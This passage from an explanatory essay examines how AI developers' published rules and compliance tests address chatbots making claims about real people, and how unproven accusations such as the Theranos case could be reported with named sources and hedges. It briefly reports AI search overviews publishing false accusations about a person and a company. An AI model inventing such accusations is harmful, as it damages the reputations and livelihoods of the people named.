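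OpenAI has revised the document more than once since then. The update of 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised it around five values, including honesty and care. Honesty now includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A falsely accused person is clearly affected, even if they never use ChatGPT.

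Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that in the rules users cannot override, OpenAI now gives more weight to the dangers of "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". Publishing an invented crime may break defamation law, even though it does not expose private information.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its "mainline, general-access Claude models" to be calibrated and open about their confidence. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An emphasis on character may work better in unforeseen cases, but it makes it harder for someone like MacIsaac to point to a sentence that the model violated.

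Under Google's guidelines in 2025, its Gemini app was supposed to avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. The list did not include reputation, although a false accusation that ends a $150,000 contract harms a company's finances. The false claims about MacIsaac and Wolf River appeared in search overviews, not in the Gemini app.

Published rules are useful only if the models follow them. OpenAI's own test of this is the most detailed. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave six models 596 short prompts and had another copy of GPT-5 Thinking grade each answer from 1 to 7, counting 6 and 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest but was also the grader, and it might have favoured answers in its own style, though the researchers checked the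 grading instructions against human judgments.

The test has no separate figure for claims about real people and could hardly have produced a reliable one, because its prompts cover 225 points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average. A model that broke a rule half the time would still pass three prompts in a row one time in eight. The prompts were also simple, everyday requests, and the test predates the current rules.

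*SpecEval* (2025), a similar audit by outside researchers, compares models with their own developers' rules, mainly using a model from the same developer as the judge. This is a deliberately low bar, because a model should at least pass when judged by another model from its developer. The audit still found compliance gaps of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers. For accusations, the closest test remains the one by Apertus's developers, whose model refused most prompts designed to make it defame a private person.

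OpenAI doesn't claim that its models fully follow its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the models do, and adds that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. Questions about obscure people are a good example, since each name may come up only a few times.

### When the accusation is real but unproven

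All these measures work best against accusations that nobody has made, and much less well when someone has publicly made a serious accusation and no court has decided whether it is true.

In October 2015, The Wall Street Journal reported that the American blood-testing company Theranos was using its own machines for only a small fraction of its tests, and that some former employees doubted their accuracy. The company denied the claims. Prosecutors did not charge its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, until June 2018, and a jury convicted her of defrauding investors in January 2022. A chatbot that waited for a criminal charge would have told patients nothing about the doubts for more than two and a half years, or for more than six if it waited for a conviction.

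Silence in such a case also favours one side. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a line from an earlier revision of OpenAI's rules: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". The point is strongest for powerful people and companies, because the public continues to deal with them while their lawyers can delay a court's decision.

Here a hedge is accurate. "The Wall Street Journal reports that former employees doubt the machines' accuracy, and Theranos denies it" was true in 2015 and would have been true even if the machines had worked. Unlike "Theranos's machines are allegedly inaccurate," it names the accuser, gives the reader something to look up and includes the reply. A percentage would add little to either sentence, because a chatbot seldom has a sound estimate of whether an accusation is true.

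Even a carefully hedged report of a false accusation can lose a company its customers or a treasurer his friends. This harm is easier to defend when many people need to know about the accusation, as Theranos's patients did, than when a chatbot repeats club gossip about Farnwick to a stranger. Makers could reasonably set a lower threshold for reporting accusations against a large company or a senator than against a private person.

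A chatbot's answer also has to change as the case does. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A chatbot can now correctly say "She was convicted of fraud," but adding "against patients" would make it a false accusation.
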